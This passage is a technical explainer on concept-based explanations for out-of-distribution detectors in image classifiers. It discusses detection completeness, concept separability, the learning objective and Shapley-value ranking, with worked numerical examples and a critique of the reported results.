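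A classifier's concepts can fail for a detector partly because accuracy depends only on which logit is largest. Suppose a picture has the logits (5, 1, 0) and rebuilding changes them to (1.5, 1, 0). The predicted class is the same, but MSP falls from 0.98 to 0.55 and the Energy score from 5.02 to 2.10. The training method of Yeh and colleagues rewards a high probability for the correct label, but it doesn't require the rebuilt classifier to be as confident as the original on each input. Rebuilding can also shift all the logits by the same amount, which changes the Energy score but not the probabilities. This may be why the classifier-only concepts preserved Energy even less well than MSP on SUN, with a detection completeness of 0.682.

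Choi and colleagues found evidence of such distortion. Across all test inputs, the MSP scores rebuilt from classifier-only concepts had a very different distribution from the original scores. Adding a penalty for inaccurately rebuilt activations brought the rebuilt classifier's class probabilities for each input closer to the original's, even though this version used no OOD images and no information about a detector. So part of the problem is that accuracy is too weak a requirement, even for explaining the classifier.

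Another reason is that ID data may not reveal that a direction matters. Consider a layer with two activations, a₁ and a₂, followed by the logits (a₁ − a₂, 0). All ID inputs have the activations (3, 0) if they belong to the first class and (−3, 0) if they belong to the second. The single concept vector (1, 0) preserves all of these activations, so its classification completeness is 1. An OOD input with the activations (3, 3) has the logits (0, 0) and an MSP of 0.5, well below the 0.95 of the ID inputs, so the original detector can flag it. But its concept score is 3, the same as for an ID input of the first class. Every g therefore gives these two inputs the same rebuilt activations, and the rebuilt detector can't distinguish them.

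Mahalanobis measures distance among the activations themselves, so it can also depend on directions that have no effect on the logits. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, rebuilt the activations of a ResNet-50 from 5, 25 or 50 concepts, using five methods of finding them. The errors were mostly in directions that had little effect on the rest of the network. Such errors do little harm to classification but could change a distance considerably. Kůr and colleagues did not test detectors, so it is unclear how much these errors contribute to the gap for Mahalanobis.

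Completeness is defined using the best possible g, but researchers have to use a g they have trained. The AUROC rebuilt with any particular g is only a lower limit on the best achievable, so some of the 22% loss may be due to g rather than to information missing from the concept scores.

Kůr and colleagues separate the two causes for classifiers. They define three errors, each a root mean square over a chosen distribution of inputs: M is the smallest error with which any function of the concept scores could recover the model's outputs, F is the error in the outputs after rebuilding, and R is the error in the rebuilt activations. If h magnifies a change in the activations by at most a factor L, then

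M ≤ F ≤ L · R

When F is large but M is small, the concept scores contain the information but the rebuilding fails to use it. In the ResNet-50 experiments, training a new final part on the concept scores reduced the error by at most about 9%, so the original rebuilding was close to the best that Kůr and colleagues could find. Those methods were designed mainly for accurate rebuilding, however, so the result may not carry over to a g trained for accuracy.

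The inequality also guarantees that F is small when R is small, so rebuilding the activations accurately helps. The guarantee is conservative (F was between about a tenth and a quarter of L · R in the experiments), and it applies only to the distribution over which R was measured. A small R on animal photographs therefore doesn't guarantee a small F on photographs of scenes. If the rebuilt activations are accurate on both, the Energy score will be too, because it can't change by more than the largest change in any logit.

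### Limits of the measure

AUROC depends only on how the detector ranks the inputs, so detection completeness can be perfect even when the rebuilt detector makes different decisions from the original. Suppose the original detector gives two ID inputs scores of 5 and 4 and two OOD inputs scores of 3 and 2, so a threshold of 3.5 classifies all four correctly. The rebuilt detector gives the ID inputs 3 and 2.9 and the OOD inputs 1 and 0.5. Both AUROCs and the detection completeness are 1, but the rebuilt detector flags every input as OOD at that threshold.

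Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) criticise AUROC for the same reason in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*. They note that a perfect AUROC means only that at least one threshold separates the ID and OOD inputs of one test, and that this threshold can fail on other OOD data. In one of their tests, an ODIN threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of ID images missed 4% of the OOD images from one dataset but 51% of those from another, a set of house numbers. ODIN's AUROC on the house numbers was still 89.9%. They propose a measure that averages the rates of both kinds of error over all thresholds. It would also miss the problem in the earlier example, because it depends only on how far the average ID score lies above the average OOD score, and that distance grows slightly, from 2 to 2.2. They also recommend reporting both error rates at one fixed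 threshold, which in that example would show the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged rising from 0 to 100%.

A new threshold of 2 would restore all four decisions, so this shift is easy to correct. The next case, with a threshold of 2.5, is more serious.

| Input | Original score | Rebuilt score | Original decision | Rebuilt decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID image 1 | 5 | 2 | accept | flag |
| ID image 2 | 2 | 5 | flag | accept |
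| OOD image 1 | 3 | 3 | accept | accept |
| OOD image 2 | 1 | 1 | flag | flag |

Both detectors have an AUROC of 0.75, so the detection completeness is again 1. The ID inputs have swapped scores, so a plot of the scores would look identical and the measure proposed by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues would not change either. No threshold makes the two detectors' decisions agree again. Someone who asked why the detector flagged ID image 2 would receive an explanation based on a rebuilt detector that accepts it. Only comparing the two detectors' scores for each input reveals the problem, and Choi and colleagues add a term to their learning method that penalises differences between these scores.

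Classification completeness has a similar weakness. Kůr and colleagues observe that Yeh and colleagues measure the rebuilt classifier's accuracy against the correct labels, not its agreement with the original classifier. With accuracies of about 92% and 90%, the two classifiers could disagree on as few as 2% of the images, or as many as 18% if they never erred on the same image.

Detection completeness also depends on the OOD data. For MSP, the classifier-only concepts had a detection completeness of 0.774 on Places and 0.782 on SUN, but only 0.593 on photographs of textures. Places and SUN are both collections of scenes, so their similar scores are weak evidence about other kinds of OOD input. Even on a single dataset, completeness can be high when the rebuilt detector fails completely on some inputs. Suppose the original detector has an AUROC of 0.95 on every kind of OOD input, and the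 rebuilt one matches it on 90% of them but is at chance on the remaining 10%, which are blurred. The rebuilt detector's overall AUROC is 0.905, and its completeness is (0.905 − 0.5) / (0.95 − 0.5) = 0.9. A user who mostly receives blurred pictures would get explanations based on a rebuilt detector that performs at chance on them.

A high completeness shows that the concept scores are enough to reproduce the detector's performance on the test data, but not that the detector uses those concepts. In a layer with 512 activations per patch, 512 random vectors would almost certainly allow an exact reconstruction, so they would have a completeness of 1 despite being meaningless. Choi and colleagues use far fewer vectors than the layer has channels, which makes a high completeness harder to reach, but even a small random set preserves some information. Testing the same number of random vectors would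 show how much of the 0.961 completeness depends on the choice of concepts.

Completeness can also be high because properties are correlated. Suppose a detector responds to dolphin fins, and fins always appear with smooth grey skin in the test images. A concept set that includes the skin but not the fin can still have high completeness, because g can learn to infer the fin from the skin. The explanation would then mention the skin, and the user would have no reason to suspect that a picture of grey skin without a fin would be flagged. To find out which property the detector uses, an analyst has to change one without the other, in the picture or in the activations, and see whether the detector's score changes.

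## Learning concepts that separate accepted from flagged inputs

A set of concepts can reproduce a detector almost perfectly without showing a user why the detector flagged an input. The network g that rebuilds the activations may combine dozens of concept scores in complicated ways, so individual scores can be similar for accepted and flagged inputs. Choi and colleagues therefore also require the concept scores of the two groups to differ clearly.

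In the paper's example, a classifier labels two pictures "Zebra", but the detector accepts one and flags the other. The pictures have similar scores for the concepts "sky" and "greenery" but very different scores for "stripe" and "oval face". Reproducing the classifier's and detector's outputs may require all four concepts, but only "stripe" and "oval face" help explain why the detector treated the pictures differently.

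### Concept separability

Concept separability measures this difference. For each picture, it uses one number per concept, the largest absolute score over all image patches, so with m concepts each picture becomes a point with m coordinates. Choi and colleagues group the points into detected-ID and detected-OOD. This grouping suits the purpose because the explanation has to cover what the detector does, including its errors.

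Let μ_in and μ_out be the mean points of the two groups. The within-group scatter matrix S_w adds up how far the points lie from their own group's mean, and the between-group scatter matrix S_b depends only on the distance between the means:

S_w = Σ (v − μ_in)(v − μ_in)ᵀ over detected-ID points + Σ (v − μ_out)(v − μ_out)ᵀ over detected-OOD points

S_b = (μ_out − μ_in)(μ_out − μ_in)ᵀ

concept separability = tr(S_w⁻¹ S_b) = (μ_out − μ_in)ᵀ S_w⁻¹ (μ_out − μ_in)

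The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The last expression has the same form as the squared distance in the Mahalanobis detector, but it measures the distance between two group means. Suppose the scores of two concepts vary independently within the groups, so that S_w is diagonal.

| Concept | Mean, detected-ID | Mean, detected-OOD | Entry in S_w | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
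| Stripe | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5² / 0.5 = 0.50 |
| Greenery | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1² / 0.2 = 0.05 |

The separability is 0.55, and "stripe" supplies 0.50 of it.

The measure comes from Fisher's linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for finding the weighted sum of coordinates that best separates two groups. In the example, the best weights are 1 for "stripe" and 0.5 for "greenery". The weighted sum then averages 1.1 for accepted pictures and 0.55 for flagged ones, and the gap of 0.55 equals the separability. Fisher's method chooses weights for fixed coordinates, whereas Choi and colleagues change the coordinates by learning new concept vectors.

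They also relate the measure to the Bhattacharyya distance. If the concept scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix, the measure is proportional to this distance. A larger distance lowers the upper bound on the error rate of the best possible rule for telling the groups apart. The relationship can only be approximate here, because the largest absolute score is never negative, so it can't follow a normal distribution exactly.

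High separability doesn't guarantee a visible contrast. Suppose the scores of two concepts almost always rise and fall together, so that S_w has 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.49 off it. On average, flagged pictures score 0.1 higher on one concept and 0.1 lower on the other. Each concept alone has a separability of 0.1² / 0.5 = 0.02, but the pair has a separability of 2.0 because the difference between the two scores hardly varies within either group. A weighted sum can use that difference, but a user comparing bar charts of the two groups, with one bar per concept, would see little change in either bar.

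Separability also depends on the size of the groups and the number of concepts. S_w is a sum, so duplicating every picture would double it and halve the separability. Adding a concept can never lower the separability of a given collection of pictures, so larger sets of concepts have an advantage. This matters for the comparison with classifier-only concepts, because fewer of those remain after near-duplicates are removed.

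As with detection completeness, Choi and colleagues define a per-class version, which includes only pictures with the same predicted class. A global figure can hide opposite differences in two classes. For example, suppose accepted and flagged pictures score 0.8 and 0.4 on a concept in one class, and 0.4 and 0.8 in another class of the same size. Both overall means are 0.6, so the concept appears useless even though it separates the groups well within each class.

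The per-class version bases each estimate on fewer pictures. With 100 concepts, S_w has an inverse only if the two groups together contain at least 102 pictures, and with only slightly more, the estimated separability tends to be too high. The animal test set has only about 75 ID pictures per class, so the calculation depends on how many OOD pictures receive the same label.

### What the learning method rewards

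TCAV and ACE offer no way to require that the concepts fit a detector. The method of Yeh and colleagues finds concept vectors by maximising an objective, so Choi and colleagues could add further terms to it. They adjust the concept vectors and g together to maximise

average of log p_y + λ_expl R − λ_norm J_norm − λ_mse J_mse + λ_sep J_sep

Each λ is a weight that the analyst chooses. The classifier and the detector stay fixed.

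In the classification term, p_y is the probability that the rebuilt classifier assigns to the correct label. Raising p_y from 0.5 to 0.9 raises its logarithm from −0.69 to −0.11. This term uses labelled ID pictures and favours concepts that preserve the classifier's accuracy.

The coherence term R is meant to keep the concepts recognisable. It equals a weighted average similarity between each concept vector and its K most similar image patches, minus a weighted average similarity between pairs of concept vectors. Yeh and colleagues scale the activations to unit length, so that no similarity exceeds 1, and set K to half the average number of images per class. A concept scores well if many patches lie close to its direction, since such patches tend to look alike and can serve as examples of the concept. Subtracting the similarity between concept vectors discourages learning the same concept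 twice.

These two terms make up the classifier-only method. Choi and colleagues add J_norm, the average squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations. The idea comes from research on training a "student" network to copy the internal features of a "teacher" network. J_norm averages over ID pictures only, so it can't ensure that the concepts preserve a direction in which ID pictures never vary. In the two-activation example from the previous section, the concept vector (1, 0) makes J_norm zero but gives the OOD input the same concept score as an ID input.

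The score-matching term J_mse addresses this problem. If S is the original score and S′ the score after rebuilding,

J_mse = average of (S′ − S)² over ID inputs + average of (S′ − S)² over auxiliary OOD inputs

In the same example, the OOD input has an MSP of 0.50 before rebuilding and 0.95 after, so it contributes a squared error of about 0.20. Learning can remove this error only by finding concept vectors that give the two inputs different scores. A single vector proportional to (1, −1) would be enough, because the logits depend on a₁ − a₂.

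J_mse also measures errors that don't affect detection completeness. In an earlier example, two ID images swapped their scores of 5 and 2 during rebuilding, which left the AUROC unchanged. Each squared error is 9, so J_mse is 9, and maximising the objective favours concepts that keep the two images in their original order. The auxiliary OOD data are necessary because a rebuilt detector could match every ID score and still accept inputs that the original detector flags.

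The weight λ_mse ranges from 0.1 for Mahalanobis to 100 million for ODIN because the detectors produce scores on very different scales. With 50 classes and a temperature of 1,000, for example, a change of 5 in the gap between the top logit and the average logit changes the ODIN score by only about 0.0001. The squared error is about 10⁻⁸, so it would have almost no effect on learning without a very large weight.

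The last term, J_sep, is the concept separability, either global or per-class. Like J_mse, it depends on the detector, so an analyst who replaces MSP with Energy has to learn a new set of concepts, which may no longer include "furry dog skin."

### The algorithm

The algorithm first sets the detector's threshold at the score that 95% of ID validation pictures reach. It then uses this threshold to sort all training pictures, ID and auxiliary OOD, into detected-ID and detected-OOD. The detector works on the original activations, so a picture stays in the same group throughout learning while its concept scores change. If about 5% of the 29,841 animal training pictures also fell below the threshold, roughly 1,500 would join the detected-OOD group. The true number is probably lower, because classifiers tend to be more confident on pictures they have trained on. A different threshold would produce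 different groups and, through the separability term, possibly different concepts.

In each pass through the data, the algorithm computes the five terms and moves the concept vectors and the parameters of g a small step in the direction that raises the objective. These steps require derivatives, but the maximum over patches has no derivative where two patches tie. Choi and colleagues therefore replace it with a smooth approximation when computing derivatives. If s₁, …, s_n are the absolute concept scores of the n patches,

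maxᵢ sᵢ ≈ α log Σᵢ exp(sᵢ / α)

For patch scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.30, the approximate maximum is 0.86 at α = 0.1 and matches the true maximum of 0.80 to seven decimal places at α = 0.001, the value Choi and colleagues use. For n patches, the approximation exceeds the true maximum by at most α log n, which is 0.004 for 64 patches at α = 0.001.

After learning, the algorithm discards duplicates. If two concept vectors have an inner product above 0.95 (an angle of less than about 18 degrees), it keeps only one. Choi and colleagues started with 100 vectors and report that 44 classifier-only concepts remained in one example and 53 in another. Both examples use the same animal classifier, and the classifier-only method doesn't use the detector, so the difference suggests that repeating the learning can produce a noticeably different set.

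### Results on animal pictures

The animal pictures came from Animals with Attributes (AwA), and Choi and colleagues learned 100 concepts from the layer just before the Inception-V3 classifier's final pooling over patches. For the auxiliary OOD data, they removed pictures of animals in AwA's 50 classes from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and randomly sampled 30,000 of the remaining images. The OOD test data came from Places, SUN and Textures. They tested all five detectors and four versions of the objective. The following table gives the detection completeness on Places.

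| Detector | Classifier-only terms | With J_norm and J_mse | With J_sep | With all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.774 | 0.947 | 0.814 | 0.960 |
| ODIN | 0.742 | 0.951 | 0.899 | 0.973 |
| Generalized ODIN | 0.769 | 0.951 | 0.859 | 0.971 |
| Energy | 0.671 | 0.965 | 0.779 | 0.943 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.715 | 0.950 | 0.880 | 0.961 |

Most of the improvement comes from reconstructing the activations accurately and matching the scores. The separability term also helps without them, even though it does not require the concepts to reproduce the scores. This is probably because a concept that differs between accepted and flagged images carries some information about the detector's decision.

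The gains also appear on OOD data that does not resemble the scenes used for learning. On Textures, detection completeness is between 0.557 and 0.618 for the classifier-only concepts and between 0.936 and 0.951 for the concepts learned with all terms. But Places, SUN and Textures all contain new content, so the results do not show whether concepts learned from MSCOCO would also preserve a detector's response to blurred or noisy pictures of animals.

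Across the five detectors, using all three terms gives the best result in 23 of 30 comparisons of detection completeness and separability, but in none of the comparisons for Energy. Choi and colleagues' statement that including all the terms has "the best synergistic effect" on the measures therefore does not hold for Energy. Adding the separability term to the other two lowers Energy's detection completeness on Places from 0.965 to 0.943, so the loss of above-chance AUROC rises from 3.5% to 5.7%. Energy's separability is also higher with J_sep alone than with all three terms on all three test sets.

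Adding the separability term J_sep to J_norm and J_mse slightly lowers classification completeness for every detector, from between 0.993 and 0.995 to between 0.980 and 0.992. Choi and colleagues' claim that their concepts always have higher classification completeness than the classifier-only ones holds for the full objective, but not for the separability term alone. With that term alone, completeness drops from the classifier-only value for two detectors, from 0.988 to 0.981 for Generalized ODIN and from 0.990 to 0.985 for Mahalanobis.

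Such small differences may not mean much. The classifier-only method should have the same classification completeness for MSP and Mahalanobis, because neither detector changes the classifier and the method uses neither detector, but the reported values are 0.977 and 0.990. This gap is about twenty times as wide as the reported margins of error, which reflect only the choice of test pictures. If the gap comes from learning the concepts in two separate runs, a difference of 0.01 between two versions of the objective is weak evidence that one is better. Variation of this size is far too small to explain the rise from 0.671 to 0.943 for Energy.

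The separability figures have a different problem. Raw separability has no natural scale, so Choi and colleagues report the relative gain over the classifier-only concepts. If J_y is the separability for class y with the set being tested and J′_y the separability with the classifier-only set,

relative separability = median over classes of (J_y − J′_y) / J′_y

The relative separability of the classifier-only set compared with itself must be exactly zero, but the reported values range from 0.444 to 1.088 across the detectors and test sets. Choi and colleagues may have used a different run of the classifier-only method for the comparison, or the figures may be on another scale.

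For MSP on Places, relative separability rises from 0.694 with classifier-only concepts to 2.756 with all terms. If both values are relative gains over some other set, the full objective raises separability by a factor of roughly 3.756 / 1.694 = 2.2. If they are separability values on an ordinary scale, the factor is about four. In either case, the classifier-only concepts separate the groups least for every detector and test set. The results for Textures are the least precise, with margins of error of up to ±0.28, compared with less than ±0.09 on Places.

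### Too much separation

Choi and colleagues also varied the weights one at a time for the Energy detector. Raising λ_mse, with J_norm included and J_sep left out, improved detection completeness without making the concepts less coherent. It also improved separability, which surprised them because no term in that version of the objective rewards it.

When Choi and colleagues used J_sep without the other two added terms, large weights increased separability but lowered detection completeness and coherence, which is the average inner product between a concept vector and its nearest image patches. At a weight of 75, coherence fell to 0.768. They illustrate a concept to users only with patches whose inner product with its vector is above 0.8, so few examples remain at that weight, and they judge that users can hardly understand the concept.

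This fits the earlier table only if the effect reverses as the weight increases. On Places, Energy has a higher detection completeness with a weight of 50 than with a weight of 0 (0.779 against 0.671), so a moderate weight on separability seems to help and a larger one to hurt. The experiment left out the score-matching term, so it doesn't show how much a weight of 75 would hurt in the full objective.

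The best weight depends on whether a user prefers a clear contrast or recognisable concepts, and Choi and colleagues leave this choice to the application. Their main illustration, which explains Energy's decisions on pictures labelled "Collie", used a weight of 10, lower than the 50 used for the separability results in the table. In that illustration, the score patterns of accepted and flagged pictures were hard to tell apart with classifier-only concepts but visibly different with the new concepts, which were also more specific to dogs.

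### The choice of auxiliary data

The learning method needs OOD pictures, and the choice of pictures can influence which concepts it finds. Ramaswamy (2023) found a similar effect for classifiers in *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations*, which used one method to explain the same model with different probe datasets, the pictures from which a method derives its explanations. The explanation for the class "hockey arena" consisted of a grandstand, a goal, an ice rink and a skateboard with one dataset, and a plaything and a road with another.

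Ramaswamy recommends probe data that resemble the model's training data. An analyst explaining a detector can follow this advice for the ID pictures but not for the auxiliary OOD pictures, which have to differ from the training data. Ideally, the OOD pictures would resemble the inputs that the detector will flag in use, but the analyst usually doesn't know in advance what those will be.

As a substitute, Choi and colleagues tried altering the training pictures with PixMix, an existing method that blends pictures with fractals and other patterns. They used the altered pictures as auxiliary OOD data for the Energy detector.

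| Measure | MSCOCO | Altered training pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Classification completeness | 0.980 | 0.955 |
| Detection completeness, Places | 0.943 | 0.940 |
| Detection completeness, SUN | 0.941 | 0.941 |
| Detection completeness, Textures | 0.936 | 0.927 |
| Relative separability, Places | 1.839 | 1.746 |
| Relative separability, SUN | 3.421 | 3.070 |
| Relative separability, Textures | 3.917 | 3.417 |

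Choi and colleagues describe the detection completeness and separability as comparable, and the difference in detection completeness is small. This is encouraging for someone without suitable OOD data, because the altered pictures show familiar animals while the test pictures show new content. But the classification completeness is 0.955, compared with 0.977 for the classifier-only concepts, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 88% instead of 90%. This loss matters if the same concepts have to explain both the predicted class and the flag.

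Similar completeness also doesn't show that the two runs found the same concepts. Two sets of directions can preserve the same information about a score but represent different concepts, as the hockey example suggests. Comparing the patches that illustrate each set would show whether a user would get the same explanation from both.

### Whether the contrast belongs to the detector

Concepts learned for their separability can differ more clearly between accepted and flagged pictures than the features the detector actually uses. The separability term favours any direction in which the two groups differ, whether or not the detector's score depends on it. Suppose the score depends only on the activation a₁, and a₂ responds to indoor lighting. Most flagged training pictures happen to show rooms, so the group means differ by 5 in a₂ but only by 1 in a₁. If both entries in S_w are 1, a concept along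 a₁ contributes 1 to the separability and a concept along a₂ contributes 25. The explanation would show a large difference in indoor lighting, although changing the lighting would not change the score.

The score-matching term, J_mse, penalizes replacing a₁, which the detector uses, with a₂, which it doesn't. If the concepts contained no information about a₁, g could not recover the original score of every input, and J_mse would rise. But once a₁ is among the concepts, adding a₂ does not raise J_mse, since g can ignore a₂ and still match every score exactly. With 100 concepts, there is room for many features that the detector doesn't use.

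Choi and colleagues later rank the concepts by how much they contribute to detection completeness, which should place a concept that g ignores near the bottom. The ranking helps less if g has learned to infer a₁ partly from a₂ because the two were correlated in the training pictures. A more direct check would be to compute TCAV's directional derivative for the detector's score S instead of a class logit. In the example, the derivative along a₂ is zero, so the score doesn't respond to the lighting.

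Results from the objective without J_sep give some evidence of how much of the contrast would appear anyway. For MSP on Textures, relative separability is 3.577 with only the rebuilding and score-matching terms and 3.587 with all terms, so J_sep adds almost nothing. For MSP on Places, J_sep raises relative separability from 1.892 to 2.756 and also improves detection completeness, so there is no sign that the extra contrast made the concepts less faithful to the detector. For Energy on Places, relative separability rises from 1.266 to 1.839 but detection completeness falls, so the clearer contrast comes with a loss of information about the detector's score.

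## Explaining one flagged input

To explain the detector's decision on a picture, Choi and colleagues first rank the learned concepts for the class that the classifier predicted. They then show example patches for the top few concepts and compare the picture's scores on them with the scores of ordinary pictures of that class.

### Ranking the concepts for a class

A user can't inspect 100 concepts, so the first step selects those that matter most for a class such as "Collie". Testing each concept alone would miss those that help only in combination. Yeh and colleagues addressed the same problem for classifiers with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a score among the players who earned it together. They treated concepts as the players and classification completeness as the score. Choi and colleagues use per-class detection completeness instead, so a concept ranks highly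 for "Collie" if it helps the rebuilt detector on pictures with that label.

Let m be the number of concepts and η(C′) the payoff of a set C′. Then

Shapley value of concept i = Σ [η(C′ ∪ {i}) − η(C′)] / [m · (m − 1 choose |C′|)]

where the sum runs over every set C′ of the other concepts, including the empty one. The result is the same as adding the concepts one at a time in a random order and averaging how much the payoff rises when concept i joins.

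If concept A alone has a payoff of 0.5, B alone has 0.3, and the two together have 0.9, then A adds 0.5 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.55. B adds 0.3 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.35. The two values sum to 0.9, the payoff of the full set. Shapley values have this property for any number of concepts if the empty set has a payoff of zero.

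A concept that never changes the payoff gets a value of zero, and interchangeable concepts get equal values. This can distort the ranking when concepts overlap. Suppose two concepts both capture fur and contribute 0.6, either alone or together, while a third captures the shape of the face and always adds 0.35. Each fur concept gets 0.3, so the face ranks first even though fur contributes more. Removing duplicates helps only when the concepts' vectors are almost identical.

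Yeh and colleagues compute their per-class payoff on pictures that truly belong to the class, so the pictures stay the same for every set of concepts. Choi and colleagues instead use the pictures that the rebuilt classifier labels "Collie", and these may be very different when the set has only a few concepts. Part of a concept's value can therefore come from a change in the pictures being compared. With no concepts at all, every picture gets the same label, so the other 49 classes have no pictures from which to compute an AUROC, and the analyst has to set their payoff by convention.

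With 100 concepts, the sum for each concept has 2⁹⁹ terms, or about 6 × 10²⁹. Each payoff also requires a trained network g, and *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) points out that training g can take a long time. An exact calculation is therefore impossible, and Choi and colleagues do not say in the paper how they approximate it. Yeh and colleagues use KernelSHAP, which computes the payoff for a sample of sets and estimates the Shapley values by regression. The detector method extends theirs, so it may well use the same approximation. For the animal pictures, Yeh and colleagues took about three hours on one graphics processor to learn the concepts and compute the values.

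*Instance-wise or Class-wise?* (2021), another paper on Shapley values for concepts, warns that approximations may slightly break the properties that make the Shapley value attractive. Yeh and colleagues' results on a film-review classifier may be an example. Their four concepts have a completeness of 0.97, but the reported Shapley values add up to 0.90. An exact calculation would have needed only 16 sets of concepts.

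The same experiment shows that a high rank doesn't mean a strong effect on the output. When Yeh and colleagues added five phrases typical of one negative concept ("wasting my time" and the like) to each review, the average score fell from 0.516 to 0.103. Phrases from a second, milder concept lowered it only to 0.364, and random sentences hardly changed it. Yet the milder concept has the higher Shapley value, 0.306 against 0.280. Yeh and colleagues suggest the milder concept may be better at picking up weakly negative reviews, which would make it more useful across the dataset. Likewise, a detector's top concept for "Collie" need not be the one that most affects the score of a particular picture.

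### Example patches and the ID profile

The learned concepts have numbers instead of names, so Choi and colleagues show the in-distribution patches closest to each top concept and leave it to a person to describe the concept.

Yeh and colleagues note that each patch in the VGG-16 network covers 164 × 164 pixels of a 224 × 224 picture, which is more than half its area. Patches chosen for an animal's face may therefore include much of the background, and the viewer has to guess which part they have in common. The patches also illustrate only positive inner products. Since the concept score ignores signs, a strongly negative inner product can produce a tall bar even though the picture contains nothing like the examples.

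In the last step, Choi and colleagues plot the picture's concept scores beside the ID profile, their name for the average scores of correctly accepted pictures with the same predicted class. The chart usually shows the five top-ranked concepts.

"Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors" opens with an example that applies the Energy detector to four pictures the classifier labels "Dolphin". Two are in-distribution (ID) and two are out-of-distribution (OOD), and the detector is right about one of each. The pictures are scored on two concepts, "dolphin-like skin" and "wavy surface of the sea". The accepted pictures have scores similar to the profile, while the flagged ones differ clearly from it. For a photograph of empty sea, a chart of these scores could show that the dolphin is missing, with a usual score for the sea and a very low one for the skin.

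How far a score must fall below the profile to count as unusual depends on the class. The profile is an average, which doesn't show how much ordinary dolphin pictures vary, so a score of 0.4 against an average of 0.6 could be routine or extreme. If half the dolphins leap above the waves and half swim underwater, the average for "wavy surface of the sea" lies between the two groups and doesn't match any ordinary picture. Choi and colleagues let viewers judge the difference by eye, whereas *Understanding the Extra Ordinary* (2024) quantifies the deviation from typical concept use.

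### Tracing the detector's errors

The most detailed case also uses the Energy detector, on four pictures that the classifier labels "Collie". The top concepts are "furry dog skin" and "oval dog face".

| Picture | Decision | Correct? | Scores compared with the collie profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collie | accept | yes | similar |
| Scene from Places | flag | yes | clearly different |
| Horse | flag | no | clearly different |
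| Another scene from Places | accept | no | "furry dog skin" as high as in collies |

The scores agree with the detector's decision in every row, whether or not the decision is correct. An explanation of the detector should do this, but it means a user can't spot an error from the bars alone. The horse and the first scene both differ from the profile, so a user needs to know what the pictures show to tell which flag was a mistake.

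Choi and colleagues call the accepted scene an understandable mistake, because furry skin is visible in the picture. An analyst who knows this might keep using a detector that they might have rejected based on its error rate alone. The picture counts as OOD because it comes from a collection of scenes. But if the fur belongs to a dog, accepting the picture is arguably reasonable, and the explanation has revealed a questionable dataset label rather than a weakness in the detector.

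In the horse example, the classifier is at fault, so Choi and colleagues also compare the picture with the profile for "Horse", where the key concepts are "round brown body" and "brown oval face of horse". The picture is an outlier from that profile too. They suggest adding more varied horses to the classifier's training data, such as some with black and white hair.

This diagnosis is more useful than a bare flag because it leads to a specific repair. But it requires the correct label, which a developer reviewing past errors may have but a user with a new picture does not. The proposed cause also remains a hypothesis, because the horse's pose or the background may have made it hard to recognise, and the top concepts would still differ from the profile. Retraining the classifier with more black and white horses would test this, but the analyst would then have to learn a new set of concepts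 for the changed network. Choi and colleagues describe the horse as a scenario and leave using explanations to improve detectors for future work.

Four collie pictures are too few to show how often such a diagnosis succeeds, even though Choi and colleagues say they selected them at random. A stronger test would cover every picture labelled "Collie" and count how many of the flagged ones lie far from the profile on the top concepts.

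### Different concepts for classification and detection

The horse case uses one set of concepts to examine both the classifier and the detector, but the important concepts for the two can differ. For the class "Buffalo", Choi and colleagues rank the concepts by how much they contribute to classification completeness, and separately by how much they contribute to the Energy detector's completeness. When the concepts are learned for the classifier alone, concepts 32, 10 and 47 are important in both rankings. When they are learned for the classifier and the detector together, the top four for classification are distinct from the top four for detection. The jointly learned set is also larger, with 78 concepts after removing duplicates, compared with 53 in the classifier-only set.

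If this result is reliable, a user who knows why the classifier predicted "Buffalo" still doesn't know what the detector relied on to accept that prediction. The result would also explain why classifier-only concepts reproduce the detector so poorly. The separability term can't have caused the difference, because Choi and colleagues left it out when learning these concepts.

However, the lack of overlap is weak evidence by itself. Two unrelated rankings of 78 concepts would share no top-four concept about 81% of the time, so noisy estimates of the Shapley values could produce the same result. The overlap among the classifier-only concepts is more informative, because two unrelated rankings of 53 concepts would share three of their top four less than once in a thousand cases. Learning the concepts and ranking them again would show whether the same kinds of concepts still rank highest for detection.

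### What the explanation leaves out

Stoica and colleagues criticise many detectors for not explaining why they reject a particular input. Choi and colleagues' method only partly addresses this, because it ranks concepts for a whole class, so every picture labelled "Collie" gets a chart with the same five concepts. Suppose the detector flags one picture because of a large watermark, but the watermark concept ranks 40th because few of the test pictures have one. The chart omits that concept, and all five bars may look normal. Sorting the concepts by this picture's distance from the profile would bring the watermark to the top, but it would also bring up differences that don't affect the detector.

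The bars don't divide the detector's score among the concepts either. Suppose a detector's score is the face score plus 10 times the fur score.

| Concept | ID profile | Flagged picture | Gap between the bars | Contribution to the lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Face | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The total falls from 8.8 to 6.2, and fur accounts for 2.0 of the 2.6 points lost. A user looking at the chart would still blame the face, because it has the larger gap. The Shapley values can't correct this impression, because they divide up a measure of performance calculated over many pictures, not the score of this one.

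Some other detectors do allow such a division. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (2025) uses weighted logical constraints, and violating one with a weight of about 4.89 raises an input's outlier score by that amount. For text, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) computes an article's OOD score with and without each sentence. In one article that contained stray tweets with emojis, removing a tweet lowered the score, while removing a sentence of the main text raised it.

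An analyst could try something similar with learned concepts by restoring one concept of the flagged picture to its usual level, rebuilding the activations and running the detector again. In the example, restoring the fur would raise the score by 2.0. But the ID profile has only one number per concept, while g takes a score for every patch, so the analyst would have to decide where in the picture to put the missing fur. Before changing any concept, the analyst should check that the rebuilt detector gives the picture nearly the same score as the original detector does.

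## Detectors that compare an input's concepts with those of its class

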